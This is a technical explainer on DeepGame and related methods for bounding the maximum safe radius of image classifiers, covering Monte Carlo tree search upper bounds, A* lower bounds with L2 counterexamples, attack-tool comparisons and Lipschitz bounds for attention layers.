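SafeCV's most striking result concerns a network that won a competition run by Nexar, a company that collects dashboard-camera footage. The network labels an image as containing a red light, a green light or no light, with over 90% accuracy. Its input is 112 × 112 pixels in three colours, or 37,632 dimensions.

Wicker and colleagues ran the search on 1,000 images. On average, changing 4.85 dimensions was enough to change the label, and the search took 0.303 seconds per image, including file reading and writing. Since each move sets all three channels of a pixel, 4.85 dimensions is between one and two pixels. In one example, changing a single pixel made the network label a red light as green with 90% confidence.

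They then tried to force the label "green", leaving out the images that already had it. The search succeeded on all of the remaining 500, with an average L₀ distance of 3.23 and an average time of 0.21 seconds. The targeted attack needed fewer changes on average than the untargeted one. This is possible because the two averages cover different sets of images, even though a targeted radius can never be smaller than the untargeted radius of the same image. If the untargeted search did at least as well on these 500 as the targeted one, the 500 images already labelled green must have needed at least 6.47 changes on average, which would mean that this network's green labels were harder to change than its other labels.

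Wu and colleagues include the same figures in the DeepGame paper. The figures are valid upper bounds on the L₀ distance, but they provide little information about small changes spread over the whole image. Turning one pixel from black to white changes the image by 1 in L∞, the largest possible amount, and by 1.73 in L₂. The test therefore shows that the network is vulnerable to tiny spots. Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that a driving system would also use other sensors.

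### How DeepGame grows its tree

DeepGame's search tree starts with a single node for the original image. A node branches into features if Player I moves next, and into individual changes of ±τ if Player II does. Each node stores the number of plays that passed through it, the sum of their final distances, and whichever of their final images is closest to the original. Each iteration consists of selection, expansion, simulation and backpropagation.

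In the selection step, the program walks down the existing tree until it reaches a node with no children. At each node on the way, it gives every child the weight

d·n/r + R·√(ln N / n),

where n is the number of visits to the child, r is the sum of the distances from those visits, and N is the number of visits to the parent. Wu and colleagues set R to √2. Since r/n is the average distance, the first term is d divided by that average, and it favours children whose plays ended close to the original. The second term favours children with few visits, and a larger R means more exploration.

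Say d = 10 and the parent has 15 visits. Child A has 10 visits and an average distance of 4, and child B has 5 visits and an average distance of 6. The weights are

- A: 10/4 + √2·√(ln 15 / 10) = 2.50 + 0.74 = 3.24
- B: 10/6 + √2·√(ln 15 / 5) = 1.67 + 1.04 = 2.71

The program divides both weights by their sum, 5.94, and draws a child at random with the resulting probabilities, 0.54 for A and 0.46 for B.

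When the walk reaches a node without children, the expansion step adds all its children at once. If the node belongs to Player I, these are the ten or so features. If it belongs to Player II and the chosen feature has 173 dimensions, there are up to 346 new children.

The simulation step then runs one play-out from each new child. Both players move at random until the image is adversarial or lies outside the radius d. Under L₂, m random steps of size τ typically move the image a distance of about τ√m, if we ignore the limits at 0 and 1. So with τ = 0.1 and d = 10, a play-out that meets no adversarial example needs about 10,000 moves, and the program has to run the network after each one. Wu and colleagues report that an iteration typically takes minutes.

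In the backpropagation step, the program adds the final distance of each play-out to the total of every node on the path back to the root and raises each node's visit count by one. Each node also stores the closest image found among its children. The average distances guide the next selection, but the bound comes from the closest image at the root, so one good play-out can improve it even if every other play-out from the same branch was poor.

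Apart from the saliency ranking, this search needs only the predicted class, not gradients, Lipschitz constants or even confidences. The drawback is that an image classified with 51% confidence counts the same as one at 99%, so nothing indicates that the search is approaching a decision boundary, and a play-out provides information only when it ends.

### What the convergence claim rests on

The selection weight resembles the upper confidence bound (UCB), a standard rule for balancing exploration against using what is already known. Wu and colleagues cite UCB in saying that MCTS converges to the optimal solution once it has explored the whole tree. However, DeepGame draws a child at random, whereas the standard rule always takes the child with the highest value.

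This makes a large difference over many iterations. In the example above, always taking the highest weight would select A another 35 times before selecting B, assuming the averages stayed the same. After that, visits to B would become increasingly rare. With random draws, B keeps getting nearly half the visits. As the visit counts grow, the exploration terms shrink towards zero and the weights approach 2.50 and 1.67, so B's share approaches 40%.

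With more children, the preference for good moves becomes very weak. If one child has an average distance of 4 and the other 3,455 each have an average of 8, the weights without the exploration terms are 2.5 and 1.25. The best child then has a probability of 0.06%, compared with 0.03% under a uniform draw. Grouping the dimensions into features helps at the first level, where one good feature among ten, with the same averages, has a probability of 18%. But within that feature, Player II again has hundreds of moves to choose from.

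The usual theory of UCB therefore doesn't explain why DeepGame's search should converge, but a simpler argument does. The search chooses each child with positive probability, and the program keeps the closest adversarial example it has found. Some path leads from the original image to the nearest adversarial example on the grid by moving each dimension steadily towards its final value. Under L₁ and L₂, every earlier image on this path is closer to the original, so none of them is adversarial and none ends the play early. Given unlimited time, the search will follow this path with probability 1, and its bound will then equal the FMSR.

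The same argument applies to purely random play, so we can't use it to infer how fast the search is. Suppose the nearest adversarial example on the grid of a 24 × 24 colour image requires five particular moves, in any order. A random play-out makes these moves in its first five turns with probability 5!/3,456⁵, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. If the search succeeds in practice, it must be because it explores good branches more often, or because many other adversarial examples are nearly as close.

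In practice, Wu and colleagues suggest stopping after a time limit or once the bound has not improved for ⌈1/ε⌉ iterations, which is 20 for ε = 0.05. They call this "1/ε-convergence", but it only shows that the search has stalled. Wicker and colleagues used the same criterion for SafeCV. They report that the search found two-pixel adversarial examples for two MNIST digits within 50 iterations, and that they confirmed these results as optimal. They could check this because a computer can try every single-pixel change.

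### Valid but possibly loose

An adversarial example proves an upper bound by itself, so neither a coarse grid nor a poor search can make the bound false. However, a play-out that leaves the radius d without finding an adversarial example also returns a distance, slightly larger than d. If every play-out ends this way, the program outputs a number larger than d without having found an adversarial example, and the true distance to the nearest one could be much larger. Wu and colleagues' proof still treats this number as an upper bound because they define the MSR as just above d when no adversarial example lies within d.

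The grid partly determines how loose the bound is. In the two-pixel classifier with τ = 0.1, the best L₂ bound on the grid is 0.361, compared with an exact radius of 0.318. If the players only move upwards, 20 of the 32 possible five-move plays reach this bound, so the search finds it almost at once. With τ = 0.02, the best bound falls to 0.326, but reaching it takes 23 moves.

In realistic images, the randomness of the play-outs is a bigger problem. A random direction in n dimensions is almost at right angles to any given direction, so only about 1/√n of the distance travelled is towards a flat border. In 1,728 dimensions, a random play-out would have to travel about 42 times as far as the shortest route, unless it reached a different border first. The tree search can correct the first few moves, but most of a long play-out happens below the tree, where the moves are random.

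The search should therefore do best when a few large changes are enough, as on the traffic lights, and worst when the nearest adversarial example changes thousands of dimensions slightly. For the same reason, a larger τ sometimes gives a better bound in a fixed time, even though the best adversarial example on a coarse grid can be farther away. The search alone cannot determine how far its bound is from the true radius.

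### Other ways to find close adversarial examples

The upper bound depends only on the final image, so any attack can supply it. Wu's thesis uses this in DeepVideo, a later tool that applies the game to video classifiers. In this version, Player I chooses among optical flows, which describe how parts of the picture move from one frame to the next. DeepVideo keeps A* search for the lower bound but replaces MCTS with a gradient-based search for the upper bound. Gradients show which changes move the network's output fastest, so the search doesn't have to find them by random play, but it does need access to the network's internals.

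*DeepSearch* (2019) describes an alternative attack that needs only queries. It uses feedback from the network to steer images towards a class border, then adds a refinement step that makes the successful changes smaller. DeepGame's play-outs ignore feedback until the class changes, and they stop at the first adversarial example without trying to undo unnecessary moves. A refinement step would be easy to add to MCTS, and it could only improve the bound.

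Salamati and Soudjani (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, present a method that, like DeepGame's play-outs, works without access to the network's confidences. It draws a population of altered images from a probability distribution, keeps the best ones, and shifts the distribution towards them before drawing again. The cost function can include the distance from the original image, so the method searches directly for close adversarial examples. Salamati and Soudjani report that on MNIST it compares well with other query-based attacks in both success rate and the size of the changes.

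### When Player I resists

In a variant of the game, Player II still wants a close adversarial example, but Player I picks features to keep the distance as large as possible. Wu and colleagues call the resulting value feature robustness. It measures how far an attacker has to perturb the image when someone else decides which part the attacker may change.

They illustrate this with a picture of a cat outdoors. An attacker who can choose pixels anywhere in the image needs to change only two to fool the network, so the L₀ MSR is 2. An attacker limited to one feature needs three pixels in the sky or the cat, four in the trees and five in the grass. In a simplified game where Player I chooses once, the best choice is the grass and the value is 5. An attacker who can change four pixels can therefore fool the network using the whole image, but not using the grass alone.

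Feature robustness is never smaller than the MSR, and the two are equal if the whole image is a single feature. Unlike in the cooperative game, the answer depends on how the image is divided into features. The weakest single feature doesn't determine the MSR. In the cat picture, changing the classification takes at least three pixels if they are all in one feature, but only two if they are in different features.

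The formal definition has a minor inconsistency. It adds up the lengths of the individual changes, while the game's score is the distance from the original image. The two agree under L₁ as long as no change undoes another, but not under L₂, where two changes of 0.1 to different dimensions have a total length of 0.2 but move the image only 0.141 from the original.

MCTS again supplies the upper bound, but Player I's nodes now take the largest of their children's distances instead of the smallest. For the lower bound, DeepGame uses alpha-beta pruning, a classic method for games between opponents that skips moves that can no longer affect the result. Suppose the program has established that the smallest adversarial change to the grass involves five pixels, and it then finds an adversarial example that changes three pixels of the cat. Player I will never prefer the cat to the grass, so the program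 can skip all the other ways of changing the cat. The largest value among the features examined so far is a lower bound on the value of the game, and it can only rise as the program examines more features. This bound applies to images on the τ-grid, and extending it to the images in between requires the same Lipschitz condition as in Theorem 1.

Wu and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 picture of a ship, which they divided into ten features by saliency. After one iteration of MCTS, the most resistant feature was Feature 4, with an adversarial example at an L₂ distance of 2.38. The second iteration found closer examples and lowered the upper bound to 1.94, set by Feature 8, and the third lowered it to 1.75, set by Feature 9. An attacker who can go beyond 1.75 can therefore succeed within any of the ten features. Using alpha-beta pruning, they found that changing a single dimension was enough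 to cause a misclassification in each of Features 1, 2 and 3. For the lower bound, they give 0.48 in one place and a rise from 0.42 to 0.56 for Feature 4 in another.

On a "speed limit 70" sign, alpha-beta pruning found single-pixel adversarial examples in Features 1 to 5, but MCTS found none in at least one other feature. Wu and colleagues count this as a win for Player I and call the feature robust. However, proving that it is robust would require an exhaustive search of that feature, and the proof would cover only images on the grid.

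## Lower bounds from A* search

Monte Carlo tree search finds adversarial examples, but it cannot show that there are none closer. For the lower bound, DeepGame searches the same tree with A*, a standard method for finding shortest routes. A route planner using A* ranks the places it could visit next by the distance travelled so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining, and visits the one with the lowest total. If the estimates never exceed the true remaining distance, they are called admissible, and the first route to reach the destination is a shortest one.

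### The evaluation function

In DeepGame, the places are altered images and the destination is any adversarial example. Wu and colleagues give each altered image y the value

v(y) = ‖y − x‖ + h(y), with h(y) = g(y)/S,

where x is the original image, g(y) is the confidence margin at y, and S is the largest sum of two class constants. The second term, called the heuristic, is the one-evaluation certificate applied at y instead of x, so it cannot overestimate the distance from y to the nearest adversarial example if the Lipschitz constants are valid.

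The search keeps a list of images that it has generated but not yet expanded, starting with only x. At each step, it takes the image with the lowest value. If this image is adversarial, the search returns its distance from x and stops. Otherwise, it expands the image by applying each of the up to 2n atomic manipulations and adding the results to the list. Zhang (2022) restates the algorithm in *Safety Evaluation of Attention Models for Image Classification Problems* and takes the largest distance ‖y − x‖ from x to an expanded image y as the current lower bound. Each expansion tries every dimension of every feature, so the division into features does not affect this search.

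In the two-pixel classifier with τ = 0.1, the L₂ search starts from (0.3, 0.4), where h is 0.253. Raising one pixel gives a value of 0.100 + 0.214 = 0.314, and lowering one gives 0.383, so the search first moves towards the border. If it skips duplicates, it expands nine images before it reaches an adversarial example at distance 0.361, which is the FMSR. Without the heuristic, it would have to expand all 37 grid images closer than that. These figures set h to 0 at adversarial examples, since no distance remains. The formula would give a positive number there, because the network has a positive margin for the wrong class.

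The returned 0.361 is a lower bound for adversarial examples on the grid only, since the exact radius is 0.318.

As with the one-evaluation certificate, overestimating the Lipschitz constants is safe and only makes the search slower, but underestimating can make h inadmissible. Wu and colleagues name FastLin/FastLip, CROWN and DeepGO as tools for estimating the constants. According to Zhang, DeepGame's code uses a smaller heuristic, computed from the margin and τ. This is possible if the slope condition of Theorem 1 holds, because S is then at most 2/D, so ½D·g(y) cannot exceed g(y)/S. The code's heuristic therefore depends on the assumption that τ is small enough.

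### Why an admissible heuristic is not enough

The usual guarantee for A* assumes that the length of a path is the sum of its steps. DeepGame instead computes v(y) by adding the straight-line distance from x to y to an estimate of the remaining distance from y. Under L₁, the distances from x to y and from y to the end point sum to the distance from x to the end point, as long as no move undoes an earlier one. Under L₂, the sum is larger if the path bends at y, so v(y) can exceed the distance from x to an adversarial example beyond y, and the search may explore that branch too late.

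Three dimensions are enough to show this. Measure all changes in units of τ, and suppose the only adversarial examples are at (−2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) relative to the original image. Their L₂ distances are 2 and √3, or about 1.732. Suppose also that the confidence margin is proportional to the distance to the nearer of the two, so that h equals this distance exactly. No heuristic could be more accurate. The six possible first moves have these values:

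| Position after one move | Distance from original | h | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1.414 | 2.414 |
| (0, −1, 0) or (0, 0, −1) | 1 | 2.236 | 3.236 |

The search expands (−1, 0, 0) and generates (−2, 0, 0), which has a value of 2. This is still the lowest value on the list, so the search returns 2. Every direct route to (1, 1, 1) begins with an image whose value is 2.414, and the search never expands these images.

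Zhang infers that because A* is optimal with an admissible heuristic, any adversarial example it finds must be the closest on the grid. This holds under L₁, but the counterexample shows that it can fail under L₂, the norm that Zhang and Wu et al. both use for their published bounds.

The L₂ search can overstate the FMSR by a factor of at most √2, provided that no move undoes an earlier one. Under that condition, the two legs of a route, with lengths a and b, never form an acute angle where they meet. The straight-line distance c between the route's ends then satisfies a² + b² ≤ c², which implies a + b ≤ √2·c. Dividing the search's result by √2 therefore gives a safe lower bound for images on the grid.

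A better repair is to replace v(y) with √(‖y − x‖² + h(y)²), which never exceeds the distance from x to an adversarial example reached through y without reversing a move. In the counterexample, this lowers the value of (1, 0, 0) from 2.414 to √3 ≈ 1.732, so the search finds (1, 1, 1) before it accepts (−2, 0, 0). Under L∞, the corresponding value is the larger of ‖y − x‖ and h(y).

### Searching level by level

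Wu and colleagues also describe a stopping rule based on the depth of the tree. Level t consists of all images t moves from the original. When the search has explored every level up to t without finding an adversarial example, it uses the distance of level t as its lower bound. If the image it is about to expand is adversarial, it returns that image's distance and stops.

They justify the rule by saying that all images on one level are equally far from the original, and Wu's thesis repeats this claim. The claim holds under L₁ if every move has length τ and none undoes another, but it does not hold under L₂. In the two-pixel classifier, for example, five upward moves can produce images at L₂ distances between 0.361 and 0.5 from the original.

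A completed level still proves something under L₂. Any grid image that the search has not yet reached requires at least t + 1 moves. Suppose such an image differs from the original by mᵢ steps in dimension i. The numbers |mᵢ| then add up to at least t + 1. The square of a whole number is never smaller than its absolute value, so the squares mᵢ² also add up to at least t + 1. The L₂ distance is τ times the square root of that sum. Completing level t therefore rules out adversarial examples on the grid at any distance below

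τ√(t + 1).

The corresponding bound is (t + 1)τ under L₁. Under L∞, it stays at τ until the search has completed level n, because the moves could all be in different dimensions. All three formulas assume that every move has length τ. A move that stops early at 0 or 1 is shorter, so an image with values close to these limits may have a smaller bound.

The depth rule doesn't prevent the error in the counterexample. Completing level 1 correctly rules out any adversarial example on the grid closer than √2. On level 2 the search reaches (−2, 0, 0), returns 2 and stops, although the nearer adversarial example is on level 3. To guarantee that an adversarial example at distance r is the nearest, the search would have to continue until τ√(t + 1) is at least r, which here means completing level 3.

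The rule also removes most of the heuristic's benefit. If the search has to explore every image on a level, the heuristic can change the order but not the number of images explored.

### What each level costs

For a 24 × 24 colour image with τ = 0.01, the number of grid images grows much faster than the bound. The last column subtracts ½D (0.208 here) to allow for images between the grid points.

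| Levels completed | Grid images checked | L₂ bound on the grid | Bound minus ½D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,457 | 0.014 | −0.194 |
| 2 | 6 million | 0.017 | −0.191 |
| 3 | 6.9 billion | 0.020 | −0.188 |
| 4 | 6 trillion | 0.022 | −0.185 |

A computer that evaluates the network a million times per second would need about two hours to complete three levels, ten weeks for four and 130 years for five. Doubling the bound requires about four times as many levels, and a radius of 1 would require about 10,000.

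The bound minus ½D becomes positive only at level 432, a quarter of the number of input dimensions. Changing τ would not change this level, because τ√(t + 1) and ½D are both proportional to τ.

Even a positive search result would usually add nothing to what one evaluation of the network can prove. Wu and colleagues justify subtracting ½D with the slope condition, which must hold at every grid point, including the original image. There, it requires g(x)/S, the radius guaranteed by the one-evaluation certificate, to be at least ½D. So whenever this justification holds, a single evaluation has already certified a radius of at least 0.208, including the images between the grid points. The search can improve on 0.208 only if τ√(t + 1) is greater than D, which first happens at level 1,728.

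The subtraction is unnecessary if only images in the original 8-bit format matter and τ is one brightness level. Completing three levels of the search tree then rules out adversarial examples closer than 2/255, or about 0.008. Changing one colour channel of one pixel by two brightness levels already changes the image by that much.

### The published gap on a handwritten digit

Wu and colleagues ran both searches on an MNIST image of a 4. Monte Carlo tree search found an adversarial example at an L₂ distance of 2.84, which is an upper bound on the safe radius, and A* gave a lower bound of 0.012. The upper bound is about 240 times the lower bound. A distance of 2.84 is equivalent to turning about eight pixels from black to white, and 0.012 to changing one pixel by three of its 255 brightness steps.

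Wu and colleagues describe 0.012 as a radius of absolute safety, but they almost certainly did not subtract ½D. Their algorithm uses the distance of the completed level directly, and Zhang's version uses the distance of the expanded image. An MNIST image has 784 dimensions, so ½D is 14τ under L₂. To reach a positive bound after this subtraction, the search would have had to complete at least 196 levels, which is impossible in practice.

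The published figure is therefore best read as applying to images on the grid. Extending it to all images would give a positive radius only if τ were below 0.012/14, about 0.0009, which is less than a quarter of one brightness level. If τ were one brightness level, the bound would be 0.012 − 0.055, which is negative.

Wu and colleagues tested how the number of input dimensions affects the gap by dividing the same picture into ten features and letting the searches change between two and ten of them. For each number of features, they ran 10 iterations of Monte Carlo tree search and 1,000 of A*. The gap widened as they added features. An A* iteration took minutes at first but could take hours once the tree had grown.

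Wu and colleagues present steady improvement as an advantage over FastLin/FastLip and CROWN, which compute a lower bound from the network's weights and cannot tighten it afterwards. But if DeepGame's lower bound grows only when the search completes a level, it will not come close to the upper bound on an image of this size.

### The traffic-sign bound of 1.463

A survey by Kwiatkowska and Xiyue Zhang (not the Zhang who wrote the 2022 project) gives a much larger lower bound. It states that a "keep right" traffic sign is certified safe against changes of up to 1.463 in L₂ distance, and that the best upper bound is about 3. If both numbers were valid, the maximum safe radius would be known to within a factor of about two.

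Their figure comes from the DeepGame paper, where Wu and colleagues use it to illustrate converging bounds without discussing the numbers. The survey gives no grid step, search depth or Lipschitz constant for the result, so the origin of 1.463 is unclear. Pixel values probably run from 0 to 1, as usual, since the upper bound of about 3 is close to the 2.84 for the handwritten digit. But the lower bound is more than 100 times the digit's, on an image with nearly nine times as many dimensions if it is 48 × 48 pixels like the other traffic signs in the DeepGame paper.

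A level-by-level search with small steps cannot have produced this bound. With τ = 0.1, it would have to complete 214 levels, which contain more than 10⁴⁷⁰ grid images. With τ = 1, the bound would be easier to reach, because each move sets one colour channel of one pixel to 0 or 1 and three moves can exceed a distance of 1.463. However, ½D would then be 41.6, so the search would provide no information about the images between grid images.

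A strong heuristic could in principle show that a radius this large is safe without visiting so many images. It would need Lipschitz constants small enough for the one-evaluation certificate to reach a similar radius near the original image, and neither paper reports such constants for this network. Without them, the search result of 1.463 does not establish that every image within that distance is safe.

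### Searching for adversarial examples instead

A* can also search for adversarial examples without proving a lower bound. Wu and colleagues do this by multiplying the heuristic by a constant, so an image's value becomes its distance from the original plus an enlarged estimate of the remaining distance. The search then tends to expand images with small confidence margins first, even if they are farther from the original. The enlarged heuristic may be inadmissible, in which case the first adversarial example found need not be the nearest, but its distance is still a valid upper bound.

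In the two-pixel classifier, tripling h cuts the number of expanded images from nine to five, and the search still finds an adversarial example at 0.361. Unlike Monte Carlo tree search, this method uses the confidences, which show when it is approaching a class border.

Wu and colleagues compared inadmissible A* with five other tools on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, leaving out images that the networks misclassified. The tools included CW, DLV, SafeCV and JSMA. The fifth, L0-TRE, comes from a group that overlaps with DeepGame's and computes bounds specifically for L₀. Each tool had a limit of ten minutes. The distances are average numbers of changed pixels, and the times are averages in seconds:

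| Tool | MNIST distance | MNIST time | CIFAR-10 distance | CIFAR-10 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 | 4.06 | 2.86 | 5.12 |
| CW | 7.07 | 17.06 | 3.52 | 15.61 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 13.02 | 180.79 | 3.52 | 157.72 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 | 12.37 | 9.19 | 26.31 |
| JSMA | 33.86 | 3.16 | 19.61 | 0.79 |

On MNIST, DeepGame changed the fewest pixels and took about a quarter as long as CW, its closest competitor. Its results also varied less between images, with a standard deviation of 2.48 pixels compared with 4.91 for CW. On CIFAR-10, L0-TRE changed slightly fewer pixels than DeepGame and was about 20 times as fast.

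The averages cover only the adversarial examples each tool produced, and the table gives no success rates. A tool that failed on difficult images could therefore have a lower average than one that succeeded on them. The results also depend on the network and settings. SafeCV's average on MNIST is 27.96 here, but Wicker and colleagues reported 14.1 in their own test.

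## Attention layers in image classifiers and how fast their outputs can change

DeepGame's upper bounds require little more than the network's predictions, but its lower bounds also require a Lipschitz constant. Fully connected and convolutional layers have finite Lipschitz constants that can be computed or bounded from above. The attention layers used in image classifiers have a finite constant only if their inputs are bounded, and the known upper bounds on that constant are often too large to certify a useful radius.

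### Convolution and three uses of attention

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, over its input and outputs a weighted sum of the values under the filter at each position. The weights are fixed after training and are the same at every position. With a 3 × 3 filter, a change at one position affects at most nine positions in the output.

Self-attention computes its weights from the input. Let X be a table with N rows, one for each position, and m numbers in each row. The layer has three trained matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, each of size m × k, and outputs

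Attention(X) = P·X·W_V, where P = softmax(X·W_Q·(X·W_K)ᵀ/√k).

The expression inside the softmax is an N × N table of scores. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides the result by the row's total of these exponentials, so each row of P contains positive weights that sum to 1. Each output is therefore a weighted average over all N positions. Most networks run several such computations, called heads, in parallel and combine their results with another matrix, W_O.

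In 2019, Bello and colleagues added self-attention to convolutional networks by running the two in parallel. Their attention-augmented convolution computes

Concat[Conv(X), MultiHead(X)],

which stacks the two sets of output channels. Suppose a layer receives a 24 × 24 feature map with 64 channels and has to output 128. The convolution might produce 112 of them and the attention the other 16. For the attention part, the layer flattens the map into N = 576 rows of 64 numbers, so each head needs 576², or 331,776, weights. The layer also adds learned terms to the scores that depend on how far apart two positions are.

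The Convolutional Block Attention Module (CBAM), which Woo and colleagues introduced in 2018, includes a much cheaper kind of attention. Its spatial attention takes the average and the maximum over all channels at each position, which turns a 24 × 24 × 64 feature map F into a 24 × 24 × 2 one. A 7 × 7 convolution and the squeezing function σ reduce this to one weight between 0 and 1 per position:

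M(F) = σ(Conv₇ₓ₇[mean(F), max(F)]).

The module then multiplies all 64 channels at each position by that position's weight. These weights don't have to add up to 1, and a change at one position affects at most 49 of them. CBAM also weights the channels in a separate step.

The vision transformer (ViT), which Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses self-attention for most of its processing. It cuts a 224 × 224 colour image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, each with 768 numbers. A linear map turns every patch into a vector, called a token, and the network adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. An extra token collects information for the final classification. Each layer of the network then computes

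Y = X + MultiHead(Norm(X)), followed by Z = Y + MLP(Norm(Y)),

where MLP is a small fully connected network applied to each token separately. Norm is layer normalisation, which shifts and scales each token so that its entries have mean 0 and variance 1, and then applies a learned scale and shift.

### How one change affects every position

Three positions with one number each are enough to show how self-attention responds to a change. Set all the trained matrices to 1, so that the score between positions i and j is simply xᵢxⱼ. Start with the input (0.5, 1, 1.5) and raise the last number to 2:

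| Position | Weights before | Output before | Weights after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.254, 0.326, 0.419 | 1.082 | 0.227, 0.292, 0.481 | 1.367 |
| 2 | 0.186, 0.307, 0.506 | 1.160 | 0.140, 0.231, 0.629 | 1.558 |
| 3 | 0.132, 0.279, 0.590 | 1.229 | 0.042, 0.114, 0.844 | 1.823 |

All nine weights changed, although only one input did. If the weights had stayed the same, the outputs would have risen by 0.210, 0.253 and 0.295. They rose by 0.285, 0.398 and 0.594 instead, because every position also gave more weight to the input that had grown. At position 3, this roughly doubled the increase.

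A Lipschitz constant for an attention layer has to cover changes in both the values and the attention weights. The effect of changing the values is easy to bound because, with the weights fixed, the layer is linear in its input, like a convolution. Shifting weight from one position to another changes the output more when the values at those positions are further apart.

### Why there is no global constant

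Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that the second effect has no upper limit. Their argument looks at a position whose input is exactly 0. All its scores are 0, so it gives every position the same weight, 1/N. Nudging its input away from 0 tilts the weights towards some positions and away from others. In the one-number case with all matrices set to 1, the slope of the position's output with respect to its own input is

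1/N + the variance of the N inputs.

For the input (0, s, −s), this is 1/3 + 2s²/3, which equals 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and about 6,667 for s = 100. With s = 100, raising the first number from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to 57.5. Since s can be as large as we like, no finite constant bounds it for all inputs. Kim and colleagues extend the proof to vectors and to every L_k norm from L₁ to L∞, and show that it still holds when bias terms are added.

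Spatial attention has the same problem in a milder form. Suppose one position has the value t and a score of 0, where σ has a slope of 1/4. If the filter gives a neighbouring position the weight b, raising the neighbour by a small amount u changes the output at the first position by about tbu/4. The output's slope therefore grows in proportion to t, whereas in self-attention it can grow with the square of the input size.

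Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so inputs to the first layer can't be arbitrarily large. Kim and colleagues point out that any continuously differentiable function has a Lipschitz constant on a closed, bounded set like [0,1]ⁿ, because its slope has a maximum there. In the example above, the variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4, so the slope can't exceed 1/N + 1/4. They add that proving a constant exists doesn't give its size, and that the range of inputs to each later layer depends on the layers before it.

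DeepGame's lower bounds assume that the network has a Lipschitz constant. This assumption usually holds for attention networks too, but we lack a value for the constant that is small enough to use.

### Bounds for inputs of limited size

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, give such a number for a single head. If none of the N tokens is longer than R, the L₂ Lipschitz constant is at most

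√3·‖W_V‖·√(‖A‖²R⁴(4N + 1) + N),

where A is W_Q·W_Kᵀ/√k and ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The bound grows with R² and with the square root of the number of positions. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, improve it by a constant factor, to ‖W_V‖·√N·(1 + 2R²‖A‖). Castin and colleagues also state a bound that doesn't depend on N, based on earlier work, but it grows exponentially with R².

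If ‖W_V‖ and ‖A‖ are both 1, the three bounds have these values:

| Positions N | Largest token length R | Castin and colleagues | Yudin and colleagues | Bound without N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 25.2 | 15.6 | 38,752 |
| 196 | 1 | 54.2 | 42 | 29.6 |
| 196 | 2 | 196 | 126 | 38,752 |
| 196 | 27.7 | 37,270 | 21,518 | about 10⁶⁷⁰ |

The last row is the most realistic for a vision transformer. Layer normalisation with a learned scale of 1 and shift of 0 gives a token with 768 entries a length of √768, or about 27.7.

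The first row covers the three-position example. The layer's steepest slope in any direction is 1.75 at (0.5, 1, 2) and at least 3 at (0, 2, −2). The bounds of 15.6 and 25.2 are therefore valid but may be several times too large.

In the worst case, the slope does grow as √N. Castin and colleagues prove that, for realistic sequence lengths, some inputs have a slope of at least √(N − 1)/2 when W_V is the identity. They also measured slopes in two language models, BERT and GPT-2. The slope typically grew roughly as N^(1/4) on ordinary text and as √N on inputs designed to be difficult. In the pretrained GPT-2, it sometimes grew faster than √N, apparently because longer texts also had longer token vectors. They did not measure slopes on images. A vision transformer usually has a fixed number of positions, so the length of its token vectors matters more.

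Layer normalisation limits R, but its own output can change quickly. Kim and colleagues say it is Lipschitz, but Havens, Araujo and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention*. They probably disagree because of ε, a small number that most software adds to the variance before dividing by its square root. Without ε, a tiny change to a token whose entries are almost equal can completely change its direction. Adding ε limits the slope, but it can still reach 1/√ε, or about 316 for ε = 0.00001.

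### Bounds around one image

A bound that holds for all inputs of a given size has to cover the worst of them. One way to get a smaller number is to use the attention weights that the network computes for a particular image. Yudin and colleagues show that the slope at X is at most

‖W_V‖·(‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²·‖A‖·q),

where q measures how strongly the softmax reacts to small changes in its scores, taking the largest value over all positions. If p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights in a row, q for that row is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂). This is at most 1/2, which it reaches when two positions share all the weight. It is close to 0 when one position has nearly all the weight, and 1/N when all positions have the same weight. In the three-position example at (0.5, 1, 2), the whole formula gives about 5.3, compared with the exact slope of 1.75.

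Yudin and colleagues tested this on ViT-L, a large vision transformer, using ImageNet photographs. Their estimate of the softmax term was on average 3.5% too high, while an earlier formula was off by 85%. They also report a tighter bound than previous ones for the attention layers as a whole, across all heads and layers.

However, this bounds the slope only at a single input, and the slope may be greater nearby. Using it as a Lipschitz constant could therefore give a false safe radius, as it did for the two-pixel classifier.

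Havens and colleagues avoid the problem with LoFAST, a method that bounds how far the output can move from its value at X when the input moves by at most r. LoFAST separates the two effects seen in the three-position example. It computes exactly the largest change possible with the weights held fixed, then adds an overestimate of the effect of the change in the weights. This overestimate grows with the size of X and contains terms in r, r² and r³. The sum is a limit δ on how far one attention layer's output can move, and this δ serves as r for the next layer. If the highest logit (the score for a class before the final softmax) exceeds the second-highest by more than √2 times the final δ, the predicted class can't change within the original r.

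This kind of bound is enough for DeepGame because the slope condition on the grid and the A* heuristic both compare one image with the images around it. Each grid point could therefore have its own bound. Other verifiers enclose the softmax between linear functions instead of using Lipschitz constants, as *GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) does.

### From one layer to a whole network

In a vision transformer, the product of the layers' constants grows quickly with depth. Each layer twice adds a block's output to that block's input. If the block has constant L, the sum has a constant of up to 1 + L. A transformer with 12 layers has 24 such additions, so even if every block had a constant of 1, the product of these bounds would be 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

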